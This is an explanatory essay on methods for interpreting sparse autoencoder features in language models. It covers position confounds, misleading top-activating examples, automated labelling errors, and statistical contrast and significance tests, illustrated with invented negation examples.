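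Dense features appear to reflect structure in the model's activations and not just be a by-product of SAE training. Sun and colleagues took the activations of layer 25, removed the directions that the dense features span, and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop version of the work, adds that SAEs with different random starting weights find the same dense subspace, although they divide it into different features.

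This is strong evidence that something in the model makes dense features appear, but weaker evidence about the position trackers, because the retraining experiment used layer 25 and the sentence and paragraph trackers are mostly before layer 10. Sun and colleagues also say that they have explained fewer than half of the dense features. In GPT-2 Small, they checked only whether dense features come in pairs with opposite directions, and found that they do.

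### How a template turns position into negation

Suppose a researcher writes a thousand sentences of the form "She did not open the door." and a thousand of the form "She opened the door.", changing only the verb and the noun. If every word and period is a single token, " not" is always the third token, and the negated sentences always have seven tokens while the others have five.

A feature for the sixth position would separate the two sets, just as it separates the original pair. Less obviously, so would a feature whose activation rises slowly along the input. If its activation is 0.1 at the first token, 0.2 at the second, and so on, its maximum is 0.7 on every negated sentence and 0.5 on every plain one. Averaging over tokens doesn't remove the difference, since the averages are 0.4 and 0.3. By either measure, the feature is higher on the negated sentence in all thousand pairs.

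Researchers comparing language models with brain activity found a similar confound. Even an untrained copy of GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, produced vectors that partly predicted people's brain responses to sentences. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) traced this to the length of each sentence and its place in the passage. Together, length and place accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained model explained in one experiment and 100% in another. The model's position vectors are random but the same for every text, so sentences in the same place get similar summed vectors.

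### Moving the sentence

The simplest check is to put neutral text in front of both sentences. In "It was late. She did not open the door", the word " not" moves from third to seventh position, and a feature for " not" should move with it. A feature for the sixth position will be active on " did" in this sentence and on " opened" in "It was late. She opened the door", so it no longer separates the two sentences.

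The slowly rising feature still passes this version of the test because the negated sentence is still two tokens longer. Detecting it requires varying prefix length independently of negation. If the plain sentence gets a prefix two tokens longer than the negated sentence's, both inputs end at the same position and the difference in maximum activation disappears. Using several prefixes of each length also helps, since attention carries their content into later tokens. It is best to compare the prefixed versions with one another, because "She" is the first token in the unprefixed sentence and that position has its own peculiarities.

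If "It was late." is added before "She did not open the door", " not" is still the third token of its own sentence, so a feature that tracks position within a sentence may respond to it as before and look like a feature for the word. Adding words inside the sentence avoids this problem. In "Late that evening she did not open the door", " not" is the sixth token of both the sentence and the whole text.

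In GPT-2, one can also change the position numbers without changing the text. Sinha and colleagues did this by replacing $\theta_P[i]$ with $\theta_P[i+k]$ for every token, so that a sentence might start at position 101 with nothing before it. This removes any influence of the prefix's content. But GPT-2 performs poorly under the shift, and its predictions for more than 70% of the test sentences were best with no shift. A feature that changes under the shift may therefore do so because the model is no longer working normally. The method doesn't apply to relative encodings such as Pythia's, because moving every token by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged.

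A different approach is to compare tokens at equal positions. "She had just opened the door" has as many tokens as "She did not open the door", and " the", " door" and the full stop are in the same places. Any difference in activation on those three tokens cannot come from their position in the input. (Building whole sets of such texts is a larger task, because the other words have to match as well.)

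Keeping token positions equal also matters when a feature fails to respond. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) used a language model to write passages intended to activate given features and to mark the tokens that should activate them. In around 30% of the passages, five or fewer tokens came before the first marked one. Most of these passages did activate the feature, but failures were more common among them than among passages with longer lead-ins. A bare test sentence with " not" in third place also has a short lead-in, so a missing activation there is weak evidence about meaning.

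### How much of the variance position explains

These checks give separate results for each sentence. To summarise how much position matters to a feature over a whole set of texts, one can compute the share of its activation variance that position explains. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* gives a formula of this kind for properties that a token either has or lacks. With one group per position it becomes

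$$R^2_{\text{pos}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_p \beta_p\,\sigma^2(v \mid p)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

where $v$ is the activation, $\beta_p$ is the fraction of tokens at position $p$, and $\sigma^2(v \mid p)$ is the variance among those tokens. If position fixes the activation completely, nothing varies within a position and the share is 100%. If the average activation is the same at every position, the share is zero.

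An invented feature adds 4 to its activation when the token is " not" and 2 when the token is third in the input. The table shows its activation at positions 3 to 6 of four sentences.

| Sentence | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She did not open the door. | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Then she did not open the door. | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| That evening she did not open the door. | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
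| Late that evening she did not open the door. | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 16 activations have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 3.75. The variance within each column is 3, so position explains $1 - 3/3.75$, or 20%, of the variance. Whether the token is " not" explains the other 80%.

Suppose that all four sentences had followed the template of the first, with " not" in third place. Every row would be 6, 0, 0, 0. Position would explain 100% of the variance, and so would the token. The feature would be the same, but we couldn't tell from these texts how much of its activation was due to each. A high share for position is informative only if the same words appear at different positions.

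A low share can also mislead. On ordinary text, most of the variance in a feature for " not" comes from whether the word is present, which can hide a strong effect of position on how the feature responds to it. Recomputing the share on the " not" tokens alone would reveal this effect, provided that there are several texts for each position. Small samples also inflate the share. If one shuffles $N$ activations at random among $k$ positions, position still explains $(k-1)/(N-1)$ of the variance on average. For the table above that is 3/15, or 20%, the same share that the feature's real sensitivity to position produced. With a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, the chance level drops to about 0.1%.

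## What do top-activating examples show, and what do they hide?

Few features go through checks like these before being labeled. The label usually comes from the passages that activate the feature most strongly. But these passages tend to have several things in common, and reading them doesn't show which one the feature responds to.

### How a feature gets its label

Most people look up a feature on a dashboard, a web page that shows its label and the passages that activate it most strongly. Neuronpedia labels one feature in layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B, a far larger model than GPT-2 Small, "phrases or statements asserting falsehoods or negative conditions". The label, which Neuronpedia credits to GPT-4o mini, covers both "The moon is made of cheese", which is false but has no negative word, and "The door was not open". A reader can't tell from the label whether both sentences would activate the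 feature.

SAEs have too many features for people to label by hand. In July 2024, EleutherAI published an automated pipeline that collects passages on which a feature is active, marks the active tokens and has Llama 3 70B describe the pattern. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. Giving the labelling model more information, such as the activation strengths or the tokens that the feature promotes, did not significantly improve the labels. The model tended to overcomplicate its reasoning and produce vague labels.

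Many of the resulting labels are wrong. *automating interpretability with agents 2*, an informal report, describes a manual check of 50 Gemma 2 features labelled with Delphi, EleutherAI's library for this task, in which 38% of the labels failed. Some were too broad or too narrow, some were factually wrong, and some described the input when the feature was about the model's output. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that was labelled as third-person singular verbs but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, the label fit the passages even though it was wrong about the feature.

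### Twenty passages that favour neither label

Suppose that a feature's 20 top passages all contain " not". Call this result $E$. Let $N$ be the hypothesis that the feature tracks negation, and $T$ the hypothesis that it responds to the token " not". Bayes' rule gives the odds between them once we have seen the passages:

$$\frac{P(N \mid E)}{P(T \mid E)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(T)} \times \frac{P(E \mid N)}{P(E \mid T)}$$

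The last factor is the likelihood ratio. $E$ is certain under $T$. It is also certain under $N$ if the feature is most active where a sentence spells out its negation with " not", which is consistent with the label "negation". The ratio is then 1, so the odds do not change, and the same would be true with two thousand passages containing " not".

A stricter version of $N$, in which the feature is equally active on every wording of negation, does worse. If 70% of the negations in the corpus used " not", the chance that all 20 top passages contained it would be $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008, so the result would favour the token by about 1,250 to 1. Because the result is certain under $T$, no version of $N$ can make it more likely, so a page full of " not" is at best neutral evidence for the label "negation". In GPT-2 Small, where so many features follow single tokens, the starting odds should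 probably favour the token as well.

To move the odds towards negation, we need a text for which the two hypotheses make different predictions. Suppose that $N$ gives a 90% chance of activation on "She never opened the door" and $T$ gives 5%. If the feature is active on that sentence, the ratio is 18 to 1 in favour of negation. If it is inactive, the ratio is 9.5 to 1 in favour of the token. One such sentence does more to distinguish the hypotheses than the whole list of top passages. It may appear in the list by luck, which would rule out a feature for " not" alone, but not a feature for a small family of negative words.

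### The strongest passages may be unusual

A hypothetical feature activates at 9 on " not", 4 on " never" and 3 on " nobody". Because " not" is common, it fills the top 20 places, and the feature seems to detect a single word although it responds to several expressions of negation. Top examples can also make a feature look more tied to meaning than it is. A feature might reach 9 on " not" after "did" but also 2 on " did" in any sentence, so its top passages suggest negation while much of its activity is on an auxiliary verb.

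Sampling passages from the whole range of activations exposes both mistakes. If a tenth of the passages that activate a feature lack the word " not", a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

EleutherAI tested how the choice of passages affects a feature's label, using SAEs for GPT-2. It wrote some labels from a feature's top 10, 20 or 40 passages and others from a random sample of all the passages that activate the feature. It then scored each label on new passages from across the range of activation strengths. Labels from the top passages did worse because they were too narrow to fit the weaker activations. The comparison somewhat favours random sampling, since the scoring passages also came from the whole range, but someone who wants to know when a feature is active needs a label that covers that range. Weak activations are also harder to interpret. EleutherAI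 found that they tend to be less related to what the feature mainly represents, so a few odd passages near the bottom of the range shouldn't overturn a label.

If every passage in the range contains " not", wider sampling leaves the likelihood ratio at 1.

### The interpretability illusion

Top passages also depend on the text collection they come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how badly this can mislead. They used a version of BERT, a Google language model, that is about the size of GPT-2 Small. They took one vector of 768 numbers per sentence from its last layer and looked for the sentences with the highest value on a single neuron, meaning one of those numbers.

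The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 included three about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences included three that began with a date, about a football stadium, a wartime pilot and the band Queen. The top sentences from novels included one in which a character takes a walkie-talkie out of his coat. Anyone who saw only one of these collections would have formed a clear and confident interpretation of the neuron.

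To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences drawn from four collections. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a mixture of all 768 numbers with arbitrary weights), or random sentences.

| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| highest value on a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
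| highest value along a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| chance | 4 of 29 (14%) |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The result for random directions is more troubling, because nobody expects an arbitrary direction to stand for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this result to how BERT arranges its vectors. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the neighbours differ between collections.

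I would not apply these percentages to SAE features. A BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, so every collection has a top ten, whereas an SAE feature is inactive on most text. If a collection contains nothing that activates a feature, the feature's dashboard should be empty rather than misleading. But a collection can still mislead if its text is too narrow. In a set of safety manuals, nearly every negation would be "do not", so features for prohibitions, for "do not" and for negation could all have the same top passages. Testing an interpretation on several collections, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, would help here.

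Readable patterns are also weak evidence that SAE training has found anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that baselines with random components scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

### Scoring a label on new passages

One can treat a feature's label as a classifier that predicts which passages activate the feature. Its recall is the share of activating passages that it picks out, and its precision is the share of the passages it picks out that activate the feature. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature for "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, because it also covers "bus stop". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but lower recall, because it misses "won't stop".

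The label "negation" is too broad for a feature for " not". It covers every passage that activates the feature, but also many that don't. This error only shows up in a test that includes negated passages without the word " not".

In EleutherAI's detection test, a language model reads the label and a few passages at a time and judges which passages activate the feature. The passages include five from each tenth of the activation range and 20 random ones that don't activate it. Suppose the feature responds only to " not", so all 50 activating passages contain it. Suppose also that two of the 20 random passages contain some other negation, such as "never". The table shows how two labels would score with a perfect judge, both in this case and if all 20 non-activating passages were near misses, which express negation without " not". Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating passages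 that the judge accepts and the share of non-activating passages that it rejects.

| Label | Silent passages | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'not'" | random | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "negation" | random | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| "the word 'not'" | near misses | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "negation" | near misses | 100% | 71% | 50% |

The wrong label scores 95% on random passages, which most people would take as confirmation, but does no better than guessing on near misses. Detection on random text is much better at catching labels that are too narrow. If the feature did track negation and 15 of the 50 activating passages lacked " not", the label "the word 'not'" would have a recall of only 70%.

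EleutherAI's second test, fuzzing, marks particular tokens in each passage, and the judge has to say whether they are the active ones. This can expose a label that fits the passage as a whole but not the tokens on which the feature is active. It can't separate our two labels, because a judge with either one would look for the mark on " not". In practice, the judge also failed to recognise the passages with wrong marks.

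Sampling can also undermine a score. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, consider a feature that is active on about 0.01% of tokens. Twenty random passages of 128 tokens contain 2,560 tokens, so there is roughly a 77% chance that none of them activates the feature. In that case, a judge who always answered "no" would always be right, whatever the label. EleutherAI avoids this by deliberately drawing activating passages. Averages over a whole SAE can also overstate its interpretability. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs, including some for GPT-2 Small, and found that the features with the largest share of the total activation are less interpretable than the rest.

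### Near misses

EleutherAI acknowledged in 2024 that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) replace them with close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They report that close negatives are more effective at falsifying labels and expose biases in existing methods. They also think existing labels are too broad and too readily describe a feature as having a single pattern, so they give each label several components and refine it step by step with a tree search. A label for a feature that activates on both "did not" and "not only" could then have a component for each, whereas a single phrase would probably reduce both to "negation".

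Similarity alone doesn't guarantee a useful near miss. If a feature activates on "She did not open the door", the most similar sentence that doesn't activate it might well be "She did open the door". The explanations "negation" and "the word 'not'" both correctly exclude that sentence, so it can't help us choose between them. We need a sentence that is close in meaning but worded differently, such as "She never opened the door", and a similarity search may not return one.

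Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) address the choice between explanations more directly. In their system, SAGE, a language model proposes several explanations for a feature, designs experiments to test them and revises them based on the results. If the model proposes both "negation" and "the word 'not'", the obvious experiment is a sentence for which the two explanations predict different activations. If it proposes only "negation", it may never test such a sentence.

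### Texts that should activate the feature and don't

A dashboard shows only passages that activated the feature. A label such as "negation" implies that the feature also activates on other negated texts, but the dashboard omits any on which it doesn't. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* uses the term sensitivity for what the dashboard leaves out, the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples.

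The study's main results come from an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 activating snippets, ten of them from the top of the range. They gave these to GPT-4.1 mini and had it write ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The researchers didn't give the model a label for the feature, since adding an automatic one in early trials had made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because some labels were too general.

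Most features had high sensitivity, but some that looked clear did not. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those were at 0.2 or less. Poor imitations by GPT-4.1 mini could also have lowered these scores, so human annotators compared new texts with a feature's examples without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts, so poor imitations were not the main problem.

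The true share of insensitive features could be higher. The researchers had to exclude rare features and those that often stopped activating on shortened examples, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. They note that this may favour simpler features. They also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider, in all seven types they tried.

One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. A feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra because a feature for algebra already does, and training for sparsity discourages activating both. Similarly, a general negation feature could fail to activate on "don't" if the SAE has a separate feature for negative contractions, like the one Cunningham and colleagues found in Pythia-70M.

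High sensitivity, however, doesn't support a semantic label over a lexical one. If all 15 examples contain " not", most of the imitations will probably contain it too, and a feature for the token would be active on nearly all of them. The study measures whether a feature generalises to texts like its examples, whatever makes them alike. A test for negation would need new texts that express negation without using " not".

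### Can a labelling prompt sort meaning from surface?

Some recent studies use a language model to classify features. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, gave GPT-4 the top 20 tokens of each feature with a little context and had it label the feature as semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction-related or other. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 XL, which is about 12 times the size of GPT-2 Small. In layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, GPT-4 labeled 41% of the features as semantic and 11% as lexical.

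Two graduate students checked 500 features per layer and changed 11% of GPT-4's "semantic" labels. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But people can agree about a list of passages and all be wrong about the feature. One of the study's examples of a semantic feature is active on "believed" in "she believed that he". This is equally consistent with a feature for beliefs about other people and a feature for the token " believed". Having more people read the same passages wouldn't show whether "she was convinced that he" also activates it.

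The classes do seem to capture something as groups. Guo and colleagues used the features to predict people's brain activity while they listened to stories, and the semantic group did clearly better than random groups of the same size (a correlation of 0.285 against 0.198). But this result would hold even if a fair number of features were misclassified. When they moved the doubtful 11% of features out of the group, the correlation only fell to 0.274. The class may therefore be good enough for comparing thousands of features and still be unreliable for any one of them.

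Top-activating examples can also be ambiguous for features classed as responding to surface form. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) classes a feature called "Reference to Number 21" as "Syntactic/Token". Its top sentences include "There were 21 fatalities." The class is probably right, but the sentences would look the same if the feature also responded to "twenty-one".

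Wang and colleagues' test for high-level features is more careful because a feature fails if a surface rule can explain the ten passages that strongly activate it, for example if all ten contain " not". Only 17.2% of 1,000 randomly chosen features from an ordinary token-level SAE for Qwen3.5-9B passed. The share was 34.8% for an SAE that encodes the average vector of a whole stretch of text.

This rule protects against the most common mistake by favoring the surface reading when in doubt. That seems a sensible default, but it doesn't make the passages more informative. A real negation feature would fail if its ten strongest passages all happened to contain " not". A feature for a list of words, such as " not", " never" and " nobody", might pass if the judge looked for a single fixed phrase and found none. Telling these cases apart requires evidence beyond the top passages, such as how the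 feature responds when the words are inserted into unrelated text.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to label features without using passages. They object that the usual labels describe what a feature's examples have in common, not what the feature itself represents. They add a feature's direction to the activations of a language model that they have trained to describe such directions in words. But the training descriptions come from Neuronpedia, where language models wrote them from top passages. The main measure of success is agreement with other Neuronpedia labels, which, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, are not established ground truth. If Neuronpedia's label for " not" features tends to be "negation", a model trained this way will learn to use that label too, and doing so will raise its score.

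## What does a high contrast score establish?

Unlike top-activating passages, which come only from text on which a feature is active, a contrast score also uses text on which the feature may be inactive. A researcher collects one set of texts with a property, such as negated sentences, and another set without it, then measures how differently each feature activates on the two. A high score establishes that a feature separates these particular sets. It doesn't establish which difference between them the feature responds to, and the sets usually differ in several ways.

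### Five scores

Suppose a feature has one activation per text: $a^+_j$ on the $n_+$ texts with the property and $a^-_k$ on the $n_-$ texts without it. The simplest score is the difference in means, $\bar a^+ - \bar a^-$. It depends on the feature's scale, so one enormous activation can produce a high score. Cohen's $d$ corrects for this by dividing by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar a^+ - \bar a^-}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_+-1)s_+^2 + (n_--1)s_-^2}{n_++n_--2}}$$

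where $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations within each set. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random text with the property has a higher activation than a random text without it:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{j,k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[a^+_j > a^-_k] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[a^+_j = a^-_k]\Big)$$

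A useless feature scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The second term gives half credit for ties, which matter for SAE features because so many activations are exactly zero. Ma and colleagues print the formula without that term. They also define a ratio of firing frequencies,

$$\frac{\mathrm{freq}^+ + 0.01}{\mathrm{freq}^- + 0.01}$$

where each frequency is the share of texts on which the feature's activation exceeds a threshold. The added 0.01 prevents division by zero.

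The fifth score is a simple count. The "specialist score" is the number of texts inside a category on which the activation exceeds a threshold, minus the number outside it:

$$n_{\text{in}} - n_{\text{out}}$$

These scores can give very different results for the same feature. The table compares three invented features on ten negated and ten plain sentences. Feature A has an activation of 6 on nine of the negated sentences and zero on the rest of the sentences. Feature B has an activation of 60 on one negated sentence and zero on all others. Feature C is active on every sentence, at 3.0 or 3.2 on negated sentences and 2.0 or 2.2 on plain ones, with each value on half the sentences of that type. The frequency ratio counts any activation above zero, and the specialist score uses a threshold of 5.

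| Score | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 5.4 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Cohen's $d$ | 4.0 | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Frequency ratio | 91 | 11 | 1 |
| Specialist score | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Each feature ranks first on at least one score. Feature C has a perfect AUC, but it could easily be a positional feature whose activation rises slowly through the text.

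The choice of score may matter less in practice. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Ma and colleagues found substantial overlap between the top 100 features ranked by Cohen's $d$, by AUC and by frequency ratio. Part of this agreement probably comes from their filters, since every feature had to reach a minimum $d$ and a minimum AUC.

### One number per text

All five scores use one activation per text, but an SAE gives one per token. Ma and colleagues take the maximum over tokens, which is less sensitive to text length and to repetitions of the same cue. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) instead averages over the tokens of a model's answer.

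Taking the maximum activation over a sentence favours different features from taking the mean. A feature that reaches 8 on " not" and is 0 elsewhere has a maximum of 8 and a mean of 1.1 on "She did not open the door." In a sentence of 28 tokens, its maximum is still 8 but its mean falls to 0.3. Another feature, which is 1.5 on every token of a negated sentence, has a maximum and a mean of 1.5 at any length. The maximum ranks the " not" feature first, and the mean ranks the other one first. A search for negation features that uses the maximum therefore tends to favour detectors of single words.

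The maximum also depends on text length. If every token has an independent 1% chance of activating a feature for some irrelevant reason, the feature will be active on about 5% of five-token texts and 39% of fifty-token texts. Cutting all texts to the same length, as Ma and colleagues did with chunks of 64 tokens, removes this difference.

### A specialist for every category

*Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, a single author's educational project on GPT-2 Small from January 2026, shows how such a score works in ordinary use. The author has only moderate confidence in the methods and low confidence that the findings extend to larger models. The project uses 70 short texts, ten in each of seven categories: Python code, mathematics, URLs, social media posts, conversation, formal prose and languages other than English.

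For each category, the author took the five features with the highest activations and labeled the one with the highest specialist score a "specialist", as long as that score was positive. The scores were computed with a threshold of 5.0 and could range from −60 to +10, because each category had ten texts inside it and sixty outside.

The first run, on layers 6, 8, 10 and 11, found almost no specialists, and the author traced this to two errors. The first was averaging over padding, the dummy tokens that software adds to shorter texts when processing them in batches. The features had activations near zero on these tokens, so including 13 of them in the average for a seven-token sentence reduces it to about a third of its proper value. Padding also makes the average depend on text length, which can differ between categories.

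The second error was averaging GPT-2's vectors over the tokens before passing them to the SAE. The averaged vector doesn't belong to any token. Suppose a feature's encoder gives 6 at one token and −2 at each of four others, before ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Encoding each token first gives 6 and four zeros, with a mean of 1.2. Averaging first gives −0.4, which ReLU turns into zero, so the feature appears inactive. With a ReLU encoder, averaging first can lower the result but never raise it.

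After both corrections, all seven categories had a specialist at every layer. With only the padding corrected, five had one at layer 6 and all seven had one by layer 10. The remaining error had therefore created a trend that looked like the model developing specialised features with depth.

"Seven out of seven" is still weak evidence, because conversation, formal prose, URLs and non-English text scored only 1 or 2. If the author had sorted the texts into seven random piles, a feature above the threshold on a single text would have scored 1 for the pile containing that text. Social media, mathematics and Python scored between 5 and 10, which is much harder to explain by luck. If a feature exceeds the threshold on exactly five of the 70 texts, the chance that all five are in a given category is about 1 in 48,000.

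The author then looked at which tokens activated the specialists. The mathematics feature activated mainly on operators such as "+", "=" and "/", and the Python feature mainly on "):" at the end of function and class definitions, along with closing parentheses and keywords such as "for". The author expects the mathematics feature to activate on Python code that contains arithmetic too, but didn't quantify this. If it does, a little more arithmetic in the Python texts would have lowered its specialist score, even though the feature itself would be the same.

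Comparing scores across layers is also risky. The highest activation rose from about 13 at layer 6 to about 37 at layer 11, so a threshold of 5.0 is 38% of the peak at layer 6 but 14% at layer 11. Some of the increase in specialist scores at later layers may come from the larger activations.

### How many features would separate the texts by luck?

An SAE for GPT-2 Small can have 24,576 features, and a researcher with five negated and five plain sentences scores them all. Suppose each feature were active on a random half of texts, with no regard to their content. The chance that a given feature is active on all five negated sentences and silent on all five plain ones is $1/2^{10}$, so on average

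$$\frac{24{,}576}{2^{10}} = 24$$

features would separate the sets perfectly. About 264 would get at least nine of the ten sentences right.

Twenty-four is the worst case. Most features are active on far fewer than half of texts. If each were active on a random tenth of texts, the expected number of perfect separators would be about 0.15. With ten sentences on each side, the expected number is 0.02 even in the worst case.

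The simplest protection is to test the selected features on new texts. If 24 features separated the first ten sentences by luck, each again has a 1 in 1,024 chance of separating ten new ones. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adopts the general rule that researchers shouldn't run a test on the same data that led them to choose it. New texts also give a fairer estimate of a feature's score, because when thousands of features are compared, the top feature's lead is usually partly due to luck.

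A permutation test shows how high a score chance can produce. The researcher shuffles the labels "negated" and "plain" among the texts many times and recomputes the score each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. With five texts on each side, there are only 252 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't fall below 1/252, or 0.4%, however strong the effect. Under the usual Bonferroni correction, testing 24,576 features at an overall level of 5% requires a p-value of about 0.000002 or lower for each feature, which is possible only with at least eleven texts on each side.

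Recording only the highest score among all features in each shuffle avoids the separate correction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this for Qwen3-1.7B, which is larger than the small models discussed here. They compared the model's answers to questions such as "what fascinates you?" with its recipes and repair instructions. For each of 200 shuffles, they recorded the largest difference in means for any feature. If the real labels produce a larger difference than nearly all of the shuffles, luck is an unlikely explanation.

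### Knockoffs in Pythia-70M

A permutation test of this kind checks whether any feature differs between the sets. A researcher with a long list of candidates may also want to know how many of them are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with a statistical method called knockoffs, applied to features from layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative.

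The layer's SAE has 32,768 features, too many for the method to handle with this many sentences, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. For each of these, the method generates a fake feature, the knockoff, whose correlations with the other features imitate those of the original. The generating program never uses the labels, so a knockoff can't hold any information about them beyond what the real features already contain. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from all 1,024 features, real and fake. The statistic for feature $j$ compares the size of its coefficient with that of its knockoff:

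$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are due to luck. Let $N_+(t)$ be the number of features with a statistic of $t$ or higher, and $N_-(t)$ the number with a statistic of $-t$ or lower. The method picks the smallest threshold $t$ for which

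$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{\max(1,\ N_+(t))} \le q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share of false discoveries. With $q$ at 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed, which implies that no more than 11 had a statistic of −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee is that the share of false discoveries, averaged over many repetitions, is at most 10%, so any single list may do worse. It also assumes that the knockoffs accurately imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generates them from a bell-curve distribution, while SAE activations are never negative and often exactly zero, so I would treat the 10% as approximate.

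Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the features represent noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can also fail because its effect is weak or because other features already supply the same information. The features that pass aren't necessarily about sentiment either. If positive and negative reviews differed in length, a feature that tracks length might pass the same test. Enkhbayar suggests that the highest-ranked feature, which is active on 74% of the inputs, encodes a broad sentiment pattern, but acknowledges that the method neither explains what a feature represents nor shows that it has a causal role.

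### Why a significance test can't remove a surface cue

A feature that responds only to " not" really does differ between negated and plain sentences. If its activation is $c$ on a text that contains the word and zero on any other, its expected difference in means is

$$c\,(\pi_+ - \pi_-)$$

where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the shares of texts in each set that contain " not". With $c = 8$ and shares of 90% and 2%, the difference is about 7. Collecting more texts makes this estimate more precise, but it doesn't bring it any closer to zero.

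The feature therefore passes all three protections against luck. Testing on new sentences doesn't rule it out, because most new negated sentences also contain " not". Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both the word and the meaning, so a real difference in either one gives a higher score than the shuffled labels do. In the film reviews, a feature for the word "terrible" would rightly pass the knockoff test, since the word does help to predict a negative review.

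With large samples, statistical significance is almost automatic. In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues compared text that contains reasoning with ordinary text, and they report average $d$ values between 0.68 and 1.04 for the 100 features with the highest $d$. With 1,000 texts on each side, a $d$ of 0.83 gives a t statistic of about 19, which remains significant after correcting for however many features an SAE has. But the texts differed in subject and style as well as in reasoning, and most of the selected features responded when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into unrelated text.

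Sometimes the confound is part of the design. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen divided the answers to their introspective questions by whether they contained any of eight nouns for mental or philosophical categories. Their ranking score averages two standardised contrasts, one of which compares these two groups. A feature that responds to one of those nouns would score well on that contrast even if it had nothing to do with introspection.

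### ReasonScore

The same issue arises with ReasonScore, which Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues developed to find reasoning features in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (*I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, 2026). To build a vocabulary of reasoning words, they compared DeepSeek-R1's solutions to a set of problems with the reference solutions. They looked for words much more frequent in the model's solutions, removed words common in books generally, and selected ten by hand. Their examples of reasoning language include "maybe", "but" and "wait".

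The score measures how strongly a feature concentrates on these words. Let $m_i(D)$ be feature $i$'s share of the average activation of all features on a set of tokens $D$. Then

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = m_i(D_R)\,H_i^{0.7} - m_i(D_{\neg R})$$

where $D_R$ contains the tokens near a reasoning word, from two before it to three after it, and $D_{\neg R}$ contains all the others. $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all ten equally. The factor $H_i^{0.7}$ is 0 for a feature tied to one word, about 0.43 for one split equally between two words, and 1 for one that responds equally to all ten.

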